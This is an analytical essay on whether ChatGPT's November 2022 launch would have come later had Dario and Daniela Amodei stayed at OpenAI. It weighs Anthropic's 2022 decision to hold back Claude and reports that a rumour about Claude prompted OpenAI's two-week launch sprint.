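# Would ChatGPT's November 2022 launch have been delayed if Dario and Daniela Amodei had stayed at OpenAI?

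## The people, the companies and the launch

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Almost two years earlier, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who led its safety and policy work, had left with several colleagues to found a rival company, Anthropic. By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, which it kept private. According to a June 2026 Reuters report that Inside Retail republished, OpenAI learned of Claude that November and rushed ChatGPT out in about two weeks.

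The Amodeis' departure took two senior people with a strong interest in safety out of OpenAI and led to the founding of a competitor, Anthropic. The counterfactual in which they stayed therefore differs in two ways. They would have been at OpenAI when their colleagues discussed a public chatbot, and OpenAI would not have had Anthropic to race against.

### Who left, and why

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 to work on AI safety. According to the newsletter Big Technology (2025), OpenAI later put him in charge of GPT-3, the model that made the company well known, and gave the project 50 to 60 per cent of its computing power. By the end of 2020 he was vice president of research and set the company's research direction with co-founder Ilya Sutskever. He did not decide when OpenAI released its models. Daniela Amodei joined in 2018. She was an engineering manager and vice president of people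 before becoming senior vice president of safety and policy, according to Fortune's *Daniela Amodei*.

Dario told his coworkers in December 2020 that he was leaving, and OpenAI (2020) announced it on 29 December. The announcement said that "a handful" of colleagues were going with him, and that a new project would probably do less product development and more research. In the same announcement, OpenAI put Mira Murati, who had led the rollout of its first commercial product, in charge of research, product and partnerships. Those who left included Jack Clark, a close colleague of Dario's, and the researcher Chris Olah. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, mentions five co-founders besides the siblings. OpenAI lost more people than the co-founders. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*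 (2021) counted at least nine other OpenAI employees who had joined Anthropic by June 2021.

Dario has explained his departure from OpenAI in two ways. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he described a group who trusted one another and wanted to work together. They believed that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, and that this growth needed separate work on safety, since computing power alone does not give a model values. Clark recalled spending half his time at OpenAI trying to win others over to the group's views. In 2025 Dario told Big Technology more bluntly that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy people with sincere motives, and that anyone working for leaders who are not is "just contributing to something bad". Fortune (2025) also reports that concern about OpenAI's leadership was part of the reason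 he left.

### Models, chatbots and APIs

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet. A model that predicts well enough can also answer questions and do arithmetic, but it is awkward to use because it continues whatever text it receives, and the most likely continuation of a question is sometimes another question. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the company's models as trained in these two stages.

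A kind of fine-tuning called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, made ChatGPT possible. It trains a model towards answers that people prefer. OpenAI (2022) described the procedure in its launch post. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Next, the trainers ranked several answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores an answer roughly as a person would, and then adjusted the chatbot over several rounds so that its answers scored higher. OpenAI had already used almost the same method for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions.

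RLHF changes how a model behaves much more than what it can do. In its release post for GPT-4, OpenAI reported that the model's abilities came mainly from the first stage of training and that RLHF did not improve its exam results. A company with a finished language model has therefore already done much of the work of making a chatbot, and the launch date depends heavily on when it decides to release one.

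OpenAI had earlier sold access to its models through an API, a paid interface that lets developers use a model in their own products without holding the model itself. When OpenAI (2020) opened the GPT-3 API in June of that year, it admitted only approved customers, reviewed each product before it went live and could cut off anyone who misused the service. That September OpenAI (2020) also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. In the June announcement, OpenAI warned that open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, were especially easy to misuse. ChatGPT was close to being such an application, and it was free. OpenAI labelled it a research preview, a trial version released to learn from its users, and VentureBeat described it on launch day as an early demo. Even so, releasing ChatGPT was a bigger step than opening the API had been.

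GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are language models, each more advanced than the last, and ChatGPT is the product the public uses to talk to them. The first ChatGPT ran on a fine-tuned model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it on 14 March 2023. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the release as the latest move in a fast-moving competition.

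Claude is the name of both Anthropic's model and its chatbot. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) appeared on the same day as GPT-4, but the Claude release was aimed at businesses, which had to request access. Big Technology dates the consumer chatbot to July 2023.

### Timeline

Most of these dates come from the two companies' announcements. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) is the source for the size of the April 2022 funding round, the state of Claude that summer and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive had led the round. Information about Claude's first training and the November rumour comes from the Reuters report in Inside Retail, which relied on unnamed sources for the rumour.

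- May 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3.
- 11 June 2020: OpenAI opens the GPT-3 API in a private trial.
- 22 September 2020: OpenAI licenses GPT-3 to Microsoft.
- 29 December 2020: OpenAI announces Dario Amodei's departure.
- Early 2021: The group founds Anthropic.
- 28 May 2021: Anthropic announces its first funding round, of $124 million.
- Early 2022: The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finishes training. Anthropic trains the first version of Claude.
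- April 2022: Anthropic raises $580 million.
- Summer 2022: Anthropic has a working chatbot and holds it back.
- August 2022: GPT-4 finishes training, and outside experts begin to test it.
- 11 November 2022: FTX collapses.
- Mid-November 2022: A rumour about Anthropic's chatbot reaches OpenAI.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- Winter 2022–23: Anthropic tests Claude privately with partner companies.
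- 14 March 2023: Anthropic releases Claude. OpenAI releases GPT-4.

### What "had they stayed" could mean

Several different histories fit the phrase, and they do not all give the same answer.

In the simplest version, the whole group stays and Anthropic is never founded. Dario keeps running research, Daniela keeps running safety and policy, and Clark, Olah and the others keep their jobs. In November 2022, OpenAI has no company of former colleagues to worry about. Later sections use this version unless otherwise noted. It is also fairly plausible. By Dario's own account, the members of the group left because they wanted to work together, so whatever kept the siblings at OpenAI would probably have kept most of the others.

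Suppose instead that the siblings stay but their colleagues leave and found a rival anyway. OpenAI would still have a competitor to hear rumours about, and the question would be only whether two senior people could have delayed the launch from the inside. It is hard to know how strong that competitor would have been. Even under the Amodeis, Anthropic had only about 40 staff when it announced its second round of funding. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and one of Anthropic's first investors, told Big Technology that he had essentially no data to go on and had to judge the people, Dario above all. Without Dario, the company might have raised less money, trained its first model later and had nothing that would alarm OpenAI by November 2022.

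The siblings might also have stayed for a year or two and left before late 2022. They would then not have been there to object when the launch was discussed, though rules or habits they had established might have outlasted them. The effect on competition would depend on when they left. Anthropic trained its first Claude a little over a year after the group left OpenAI. At the same pace, a group that left after about the autumn of 2021 would not have had a chatbot when ChatGPT came out, although rumours of an unfinished one might still have worried OpenAI. If the group had left in the summer of 2022, OpenAI would have avoided most of that competitive pressure and still had the group's work on GPT-3.5.

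The answer also depends on why they stayed. If Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had kept them by promising them a veto over releases, a later launch would follow almost from the premise, and the exercise would teach us little. It is more useful to assume that the group found its disagreements with the leadership bearable and kept the posts it held in December 2020, with no new powers.

### Three effects on the date

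If the whole group had stayed, the launch date could have moved for three reasons. The restraint effect is any delay that would have come from the Amodeis arguing for caution inside OpenAI. The rivalry effect is any delay that would have come from Anthropic not existing as a competitor. The retained-team effect is any speeding up that would have come from OpenAI keeping the researchers who left for Anthropic. This last effect deserves to be taken seriously because those researchers had done work that ChatGPT grew out of. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding, it listed its team's earlier research, which included GPT-3 and learning from human preferences, the line of work behind RLHF.

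Adding up the three effects will not quite give the answer, because they overlap. If OpenAI would have waited until March 2023 simply because it saw no rival, even a successful argument from Dario for waiting until January would have changed nothing. The effects could also strengthen each other. A company that does not expect to be overtaken is more likely to listen to calls for patience, so the absence of Anthropic might have made the Amodeis more persuasive than they could have been in the real November of 2022.

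"Delayed" here means later than 30 November 2022, by any amount. The launch means the first time OpenAI opened a general chatbot to the public, under any name and on any model, so an assistant released in spring 2023 and running on GPT-4 would count as a late ChatGPT. OpenAI officials at one point considered such a launch, in March 2023, according to the Reuters report in Inside Retail. If they had released the assistant on the same day as GPT-4, the delay would have been about fifteen weeks. A delay of a few weeks is likely if OpenAI rushed at the end and would not have done so had the Amodeis stayed. A delay of a year is a much bigger claim, because OpenAI would have needed some reason to withhold a finished model for that long.

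## The view that the Amodeis would have argued for holding ChatGPT back

The best evidence that the Amodeis would have restrained OpenAI is that their own company, Anthropic, kept a similar chatbot private in 2022. Anthropic had the chatbot a few months before ChatGPT came out and stood to gain from releasing it. If the Amodeis held back even then, they would probably have urged OpenAI to do the same.

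### The decision not to release Claude

Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, gives the fullest account. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 people and had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei had seen. Dario knew that releasing it could bring the company fame and money, but he worried about the consequences and had his staff keep testing it internally instead. According to Perrigo, he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Looking back, Dario suspected that he had been right, but added that "it's not totally clear-cut".

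Anthropic had already explained why it held Claude back in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay it posted on 8 March 2023, six days before it opened Claude to businesses. It wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It started to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Anthropic did not mention a race in that passage, but it said that it kept most of its work on more capable models unpublished to avoid speeding up AI progress. Elsewhere in the essay, it warned that fast progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems.

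Dario has since given the race more weight. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, in early 2025, he said that Anthropic had delayed the first Claude by "roughly six months" because the technology was so new that the company was unsure how safe it was, and because it was unsure that it wanted to be the one to start a race. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath, as NDTV reported, that Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. Once another company had released a chatbot, Anthropic concluded that the race had begun and that it could release its own. Dario thought the world had probably gained "a few months" and Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

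Some people attribute a larger figure to Ben Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, who supposedly said that holding Claude back gained the world about six months. Mann gave a 75-minute interview to Lenny's Podcast in July 2025, but the transcript, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), contains no such statement or any other discussion of the 2022 decision. Software produced the transcript and might have dropped a passage, but the chapter list in Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment* has no item on the subject either. The number may come from Dario's "roughly six months", his estimate of how late Claude was. The world gained less than that, because ChatGPT came out partway through the delay.

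### How long Anthropic waited

The accounts differ on when Claude was ready. The Reuters report dates the first version to early 2022, Anthropic dates it to the spring, and Perrigo writes that the company finished the chatbot in the summer. All three could be right, since one account may mean an early model and another a more polished one. Dario's figure of six months fits the summer date best, because six months before Claude's release in March 2023 is mid-September 2022.

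The date Claude became usable matters because only the wait before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 shows that Anthropic was unwilling to go first. By Perrigo's dates, Anthropic waited about three months. If Claude was usable as soon as Anthropic had trained it in the spring, the wait was six to nine months.

The race that Dario feared had started once ChatGPT came out, yet Anthropic took another fifteen weeks to offer Claude to businesses and did not release a consumer chatbot until July 2023. Fear of starting a race cannot explain that delay. Unfinished safety tests might, but so might an unfinished product, and if the product was not ready in December, it was probably not ready in September either.

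### What Anthropic kept private

Some outsiders did use Claude before its release. According to Silicon Republic's *There’s a new ChatGPT rival in town and its name is Claude*, Anthropic spent the few months before March 2023 testing it with partners including the productivity company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Scale, which sells data and tools to AI developers, tried Claude through a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Scale's staff could publish their impressions only after Anthropic changed its rules on what testers could post.

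Access stayed narrow even after the official launch. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* described the product at launch as a closed beta, available to customers through a website or an API. VentureBeat later reported that Anthropic still called the chat service a "private alpha" and was letting in a few people at a San Francisco meetup while tens of thousands were on a waiting list. These trials all seem to date from the winter of 2022–23 or later. The only uses of Claude before ChatGPT that Anthropic has described are its own research and testing.

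The best evidence that Claude was comparable to ChatGPT also comes from Scale, whose staff tested the two side by side in early 2023. Claude could take in longer texts than any publicly known OpenAI model at the time, though not reliably. It was also better at jokes and more likely to refuse inappropriate requests. ChatGPT was better with code. When asked five times what a short program would output, ChatGPT was right four times and Claude was always wrong. Both did badly on a question from an actuarial exam, which ChatGPT got right once in ten attempts and Claude once in five. Scale concluded that Claude was "a serious competitor to ChatGPT". But Anthropic had had months to improve Claude by then, and the version it held back the previous summer may have been weaker.

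Judging by how Anthropic released Claude, the Amodeis might have proposed that OpenAI start with a private trial with a few partners, then give access to approved businesses, and only later release a version for everyone. They would probably not have asked the company to shelve its chatbot for good. The idea would have been familiar, because OpenAI had opened the GPT-3 API in a similar way in 2020, while Dario was running its research. It would still have delayed the public launch. With Claude, the public version came about four months after businesses got access.

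### Why a costly choice counts as evidence

An action that requires a sacrifice is harder to fake than a claim to care about safety. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University. They define a costly signal as a statement or action that will cause the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down or fails to keep its word.

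The brief describes four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs** are part of the price from the start, as when a government builds testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs** fall due in the future, for example when a company agrees to continuing checks on its use of AI chips.
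- **Reducible costs** are paid up front but can be earned back over time. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is one example.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner then contrast Claude's delay with ChatGPT's release, which they say seemed to push other companies into cutting corners. In their view, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid causing such a rush by waiting until someone else had released a similar product. They class what Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost, which would include the customers and attention that later went to ChatGPT. Toner was publicly praising a competitor's restraint while she sat on OpenAI's board.

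Claude's delay does not fit the definition perfectly, because a signal needs an audience and the public did not know about Claude in the summer of 2022. Anthropic had also not promised anyone that it would wait. The secrecy makes the decision better evidence of what the Amodeis believed, since people who hold back a product without telling the public are probably not doing it for show. Once the story came out, Anthropic did earn back some of the cost, in the brief's terms. According to Perrigo, many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money, and they found Dario more credible than other AI executives who gave similar warnings.

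It also matters how much Dario expected to lose. Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but he was writing after ChatGPT had become a huge success. In the summer of 2022 no chatbot had attracted an audience like ChatGPT's, so Dario may have thought he was giving up only a useful head start and some publicity.

### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Nearly everything known about the motive comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking careful. It published its first account days before it began selling Claude, when it needed to explain why a company worried about racing was entering the market. The later accounts come from Dario Amodei, its chief executive, speaking two to four years after the decision. The explanation has also become simpler. In 2023 the company talked about safety research and the gap between Claude and other models, but by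 2026 Dario was talking mainly about an arms race.

The basic facts are still fairly secure. Reuters gives a similar date for the first Claude, and nobody disputes that ChatGPT reached the public first. The explanation has changed less than it appears to have, because worrying about speeding up AI progress is much the same as worrying about starting a race. Dario's remarks about how much the decision cost are weak evidence, since they make him look good. His admission that he is not sure the decision was right is somewhat more convincing.

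In November 2022, OpenAI reportedly heard a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch. That is harder to fit into this account, because it would mean Anthropic was preparing to go first. Neither Anthropic's essay nor Dario's later interviews mention such a plan. The rumour may have been wrong, or someone may have mistaken a private trial for a public launch.

Money could also help explain why Anthropic changed course. FTX, which had invested $500 million in the company, collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Dario says ChatGPT left Anthropic free to release Claude, but losing a major backer also gave the company more reason to look for income. Even if the need for money hastened the release in March, it does not explain why Anthropic had waited the previous summer.

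### Other reasons to wait

Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot is weaker evidence of unusual caution if a less cautious company would probably have waited too, for other reasons. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that people as worried about safety as the Amodeis would hold back such a chatbot nine times out of ten. If an ordinary start-up would do so only one time in ten, the decision multiplies the odds that Anthropic was unusually cautious by nine. If an ordinary start-up would do so six times in ten for practical reasons, those odds rise by only half.

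Anthropic had several reasons not to release a chatbot. It was still mostly a research company, and in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, Mann recalls that he started the product team from scratch and had to convince the whole company that it needed a product. Dario told Fortune in December 2025 that the founders had no idea at first how or when they would make money. According to Big Technology, the company tried to stay below 150 employees until its consumer chatbot took off in 2023, and Eric Schmidt expected his investment to produce "a very interesting research lab". A free public chatbot would have needed a lot of computing power and staff to deal with users and abuse. A group of about 50 could easily have decided that this was not the kind of work it wanted to do, whatever its views on an arms race.

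Anthropic could have launched something smaller, though. By the summer of 2022 it had raised about $700 million, which was enough to hire people and rent computers. It could also have sold Claude to a handful of businesses, roughly as it did the following year. Its size is therefore a better explanation for not launching something like ChatGPT than for launching nothing at all. However, the money also weakens the case that Anthropic held back out of restraint, because waiting was less of a sacrifice than it would have been for a start-up running out of cash.

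The group could still have slowed ChatGPT's launch even if it simply lacked interest in products. If its members were slow to launch a chatbot at Anthropic because they preferred research, many of them would have had the same preference at OpenAI. They might not have fought hard against ChatGPT for that reason alone, but they would have been less likely to push for it.

Anthropic kept holding products back after it had grown, when a shortage of staff or customers could no longer explain such decisions. Mann described a prototype consumer app in which Claude operated a person's computer. The company could not make it safe enough, so it released only a version for developers. In April 2026, according to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its cybersecurity abilities and gave access only to selected partners.

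But Anthropic has sometimes gone first. Perrigo notes that Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable model available to the public when Anthropic released it in March 2024. Even the March 2023 essay described the gap between Claude and the best public models only as "smaller", which suggests that the company still thought Claude was ahead. The Amodeis seem to have been much more reluctant to start a race than to compete in one already under way.

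### From founder to adviser

At Anthropic, Dario was chief executive, and the decision about Claude was his. At OpenAI he would have been one of several executives, without the final say over releases, and he might have acted differently. He might have concentrated on GPT-4 and left a free trial of an older model to others. He might also have seen the research preview as a minor release and saved his influence for a more powerful system.

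Recommending a delay is also easier than carrying one out. At Anthropic, Dario had to accept the lost income and explain the delay to his investors and staff. As an adviser at OpenAI, he could have recommended waiting with little risk to himself. If he was willing to hold back his own company's product, he would probably at least have argued for holding back OpenAI's.

Dario's record at OpenAI supports this. According to Big Technology, he wrote long documents about values and technology, including one that compared companies serving the market with companies serving the public. Some colleagues admired them, while others thought he was claiming territory. Some also felt he was too concerned with keeping the technology's potential secret and with working with the government. He and the people around him disagreed strongly with OpenAI's leaders about when to release models and how to deploy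 them. Mann recalls Altman describing OpenAI as three tribes, devoted to safety, research and the start-up, that had to keep one another in check. The Amodeis' group, which already had a habit of arguing, would have been a large part of the safety tribe.

Dario could have made the same argument at OpenAI that he says persuaded him to withhold Claude in 2022. In the main version of the counterfactual, Anthropic doesn't exist, so OpenAI would have been the company deciding whether to go first. The argument would have been weaker if his colleagues had left and founded a rival without him. Dario thought Anthropic was free to release Claude once ChatGPT was out, so he might also have accepted a quick release at OpenAI if he believed a competitor was about to launch.

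We also can't assume that Dario would have had the same views if he had stayed at OpenAI. At CFR, he said that he and his colleagues left because they did not think OpenAI's leaders were taking safety seriously. The convictions that made him leave may be the same ones that led him to hold back Claude. A Dario who stayed until 2022 might have trusted OpenAI's leaders more, or cared less about the disagreement, and in either case we should expect him to have objected less. He could also have kept his views and stayed for some other reason, such as loyalty to his team or access to OpenAI's computing power.

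Some of his own beliefs also support releasing models. At the same event he said that developers do not truly know what a model can do "until they're deployed to a million people", which is close to OpenAI's reason for launching ChatGPT as a research preview. But he said this in 2025, after ChatGPT had shown how much a public release could reveal, and he may not have thought so in 2022. Anthropic also warned in its essay against being so cautious that safety researchers would only ever study systems far behind the best ones. That argument supports building powerful models more than releasing them to the public, but it shows that the company did not consider delay good in itself.

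Most of this evidence concerns Dario. Daniela's job in charge of safety and policy would have given her a reason to comment on a public chatbot, and as Anthropic's president she helped run the company that held Claude back. She would therefore probably have been on the same side, but there is much less evidence of what she thought about the decision in 2022 or how strongly she would have argued.

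The Amodeis would very likely have argued against a quick public launch if they had still been at OpenAI and no rival had been close. It is less clear how long they would have wanted to wait. If they had only asked for more testing and a trial with partners, the delay might have been a few months, as it was for Claude. If they had insisted that OpenAI should not be first, the delay would have had no fixed end, because it would have depended on when Google or another company released a chatbot. It would have been much harder to persuade colleagues who already had a working product to accept that.

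## The view that without Anthropic OpenAI would not have hurried

Even if nobody at OpenAI had listened to the Amodeis, their staying could have delayed ChatGPT, because OpenAI would not have had Anthropic to worry about. Reporters have found that OpenAI meant to release a chatbot with GPT-4 in early 2023 and changed its plans when it heard about Anthropic's chatbot. If they are right, and nothing else would have made OpenAI hurry, the launch would have come about three and a half months later.

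This argument requires less guesswork about personalities than the argument about restraint, which depends on how hard Dario would have argued and whether Altman would have listened. It holds only if OpenAI was planning a later launch in the autumn of 2022 and gave up that plan because of news about Anthropic.

### How the story became more specific

The New York Times gave the first account in February 2023, citing three people who knew about OpenAI's plans. OpenAI had intended to release chatbots alongside GPT-4 in early 2023, but executives grew worried that "rival companies" would release theirs first. The newspaper did not name the companies, and many readers would have thought of Google before Anthropic.

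In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described in The Atlantic rumours inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and an order from OpenAI's leaders to launch one within weeks. They had interviewed ten current and former employees, according to *The Saga at OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Hao (Hendrix, 2023). Hao's book *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, added that the rumour was wrong, because Anthropic was not planning to launch its chatbot any time soon.

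The most detailed version is the June 2026 Reuters report in Inside Retail, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's most advanced models, while co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. Officials at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of the four recalled the sudden change as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

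Over three years, the accounts became more specific, with "rival companies" replaced by Anthropic, the executives by Altman and early 2023 by March. Sources often say more as time passes, because they change jobs and old plans stop being sensitive, but their memories also change. In February 2023 Anthropic was a small company without a product on sale. By June 2026 it was OpenAI's main competitor, and both companies were preparing to go public. An employee who had worried about several companies in 2022 might by then remember only Anthropic.

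The Atlantic's article reduces this risk somewhat, because it named Anthropic in 2023, only a year after the events and long before the two companies were close to equals. Details that first appeared in 2026, such as Altman's personal order and the month of March, deserve less confidence.

### Whether the reports are independent

The three news organisations could have had as many as seventeen sources between them or as few as ten, depending on how many people spoke to more than one organisation. Some overlap is likely, because few people at any company know why its executives changed a release date. Even ten may be too many, because Hao and Warzel interviewed ten people for an article about a much broader conflict, and some of them may have known nothing about the rumour.

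Hao's article and her book are also best treated as one investigation. Willison (2023), in the blog post *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, noted that the article drew on Hao's research for the book. The many copies of the Reuters report add no further evidence either. Daily Sabah, for instance, published almost the same text as Inside Retail, with the same four unnamed people.

The three remaining investigations are by different reporters, and none contradicts the others on the main point, that OpenAI brought its launch forward because it feared a competitor. In two of the three, that competitor is Anthropic.

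The sources may have had motives. In the interview with Hendrix, Hao said that people were leaking a great deal to the press and that it was unclear who was driving the stories. She was talking about Altman's firing, but her article came out the same week. Willison read the article as strong support for the theory that the firing came from a disagreement between people who wanted to sell products quickly and those who wanted to move carefully. Employees on the careful side had a reason to describe ChatGPT as rushed. But they cannot have invented the story during the crisis, because The New York Times had reported the change of plan nine months earlier.

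People who worked on ChatGPT have confirmed under their own names that the launch was hurried. According to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), a copy of an article from The Verge, the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and began a two-week sprint. The same article gives a different account of who decided. With two weeks left in November, Schulman "made the final call" to launch on the last day of the month.

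Both accounts could be accurate. Altman may have demanded a chatbot as soon as possible, and Schulman, whose project was closest to being ready, may have chosen the date. In that case OpenAI hurried because of Anthropic and would have launched later without it. If Schulman instead chose the date because his early testers liked the product, the rumour may have done little more than confirm a decision he was already close to making. Schulman did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

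The two-week sprint is therefore close to certain, but the reason given for it comes from unnamed sources. Three teams of reporters heard much the same reason over more than three years, so it was probably at least one of the reasons, though it is harder to say whether it was the only one.

### Why Anthropic would have worried OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders had worked with Dario and his colleagues for years and knew they could build a good language model. OpenAI could have dismissed a similar rumour about an unknown start-up of Anthropic's size much more easily.

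The rivalry was also personal. Reuters reported that many OpenAI employees had taken the group's departure as a rebuke of Altman's approach. If Anthropic had released the first popular chatbot, OpenAI would have been beaten by people who had left because they thought it was careless. That would have embarrassed Altman in a way that a Google launch would not have.

Reuters reported a more recent example of the same behaviour. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially with US regulators to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI followed a week later. When OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, clashed with Altman over whether the company could be ready so soon, he reportedly told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that people now expect each company to answer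 the other's releases quickly.

The example is only weak evidence about 2022. OpenAI had already told some investors that it might go public as early as September 2026, so it was not simply copying Anthropic, and Altman said publicly that he did not want to rush. Relations between the two companies had also become much worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly discussed merging with Anthropic under Dario's leadership and angered many OpenAI employees. In 2022, Altman had fewer reasons to care about what Anthropic did.

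### The plan that OpenAI dropped

If OpenAI had kept to the earlier plan and released its first public chatbot with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the launch would have come 104 days after 30 November 2022. This is the best single estimate of the rivalry effect, but it uses GPT-4's actual release date, and nobody has reported that OpenAI had already chosen that date in November.

The March date may partly reflect hindsight. The people who spoke to Reuters in 2026 knew when GPT-4 had come out, so they could easily have remembered a plan to launch "with GPT-4" as a plan to launch in March. The New York Times published its account before GPT-4 was released, so its sources could not have made that mistake, and they said only "early 2023". A launch on 31 January would have come 62 days after the actual one, and a launch on 31 March 121 days after.

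It is also unclear how firm the plan was. Reuters reports that officials "considered" the March launch "at one point", and companies consider many launches that never happen. OpenAI could have dropped the idea for some other reason and released Schulman's simpler chat interface in December or January, a delay of only a few weeks.

The delay could also have been longer than 104 days, because software often runs late and a joint launch has to wait for whichever product is finished last. If the assistant had been ready in January but GPT-4 had needed testing until May, OpenAI would have had to hold the assistant for four months or abandon the joint launch.

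GPT-4's release date might also have moved, though it is hard to say in which direction. ChatGPT must have taken staff away from GPT-4, first for the sprint to launch it and then to support its users, who numbered a million within five days. Without that distraction, OpenAI might have finished testing GPT-4 sooner. But ChatGPT's success also gave the company a large audience and alarmed its competitors, which were both reasons to release a better model quickly. Without that pressure, OpenAI might have spent longer on testing, and the Amodeis would probably have encouraged it to.

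If the fear of Anthropic was decisive, a delay of one to five months seems reasonable, with three or four the most likely. A delay of a year would need some further cause.

A later launch would not necessarily have been safer. Under the dropped plan, the first chatbot that most people tried would have run on GPT-4, a considerably stronger model than GPT-3.5. OpenAI would have had more time to test it but no experience of how millions of people use and misuse such a product.

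### Why a mistaken rumour was enough

According to Reuters, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which was true, but according to Hao's book, it heard that Anthropic was about to launch one, which was false. Most likely, people heard accurate news about Claude and got the launch date wrong as they passed it on.

Anthropic's later behaviour supports Hao's account. Anthropic waited until March to launch, though a company that was ready in late November or December would have had little reason to stop after ChatGPT appeared. The collapse of FTX had also made it a bad time for an expensive public launch.

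The rumour had as much effect as if it had been true, because Altman had to act on what he believed in November and could not know what Anthropic would do in December. He also needed little evidence, since hurrying is worthwhile whenever the expected loss from coming second is greater than the harm done by hurrying. If coming second would hurt a company ten times as much as hurrying, it should hurry whenever it thinks the chance that a rival is about to launch is above one in ten, so it can be right to act on a rumour it believes is probably false.

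OpenAI could hurry without much extra work or risk. The GPT-3.5 model had been finished for months, and much of the rest of the system was already built by mid-November, according to Kim, a member of the team quoted by techyes. OpenAI could also limit the damage from a poor launch by calling the product a research preview. The launch was so quiet that many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison.

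The same passage raises a difficulty for the rivalry effect. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. If OpenAI expected so few users, it is not obvious why launching second would have seemed so bad. But the people who placed bets may not have been the people who set the date. Executives may also have cared about their standing with investors and researchers, who would notice which company had launched first even if the public did not. And if little seemed to be at stake, hurrying would have seemed to have little downside too, so OpenAI could still have preferred a quick launch.

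The executives also seem to have been undecided. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that they spent a whole meeting in the weeks before the launch debating whether to release ChatGPT at all, according to a summary by OODA Loop. People were "not 100% sure" that it was right or worth their time, so news of a competitor could have settled the matter. But if the meeting took place before the rumour arrived, OpenAI was already considering an early release and might have agreed to one anyway.

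Anthropic's secrecy made the problem worse, because OpenAI apparently learned that Claude existed but not that Anthropic was deliberately holding it back. A public promise to wait might have reassured OpenAI, but it would also have confirmed that Anthropic had a chatbot worth holding back, and Altman might not have believed a promise that Anthropic could quickly break.

Holding Claude back may therefore have gained the world less time than it seems. By Perrigo's dates, Anthropic's restraint delayed the start of the race by about three months. But if Anthropic had never existed, the race might not have started until March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's actual launch. On these rough figures, Anthropic's existence brought the race forward by about as much time as its restraint delayed it.

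### What OpenAI's staff may have known about Claude

People interested in AI safety were discussing this possibility months before The Atlantic named Anthropic. In March 2023, when Anthropic published its essay on safety, readers of an online forum debated whether the company deserved credit for keeping Claude private. One commenter thought it did, because an earlier release would probably have brought Anthropic a lot of investment and attention. Another asked whether news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, in which case keeping Claude private might have done little to prevent a race.

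The second commenter's best guess was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and found it very impressive. The commenter gave this only about a 30 per cent chance of being true, since there were many other possible explanations. Repeating the claim without that number makes the commenter sound much more confident than they were.

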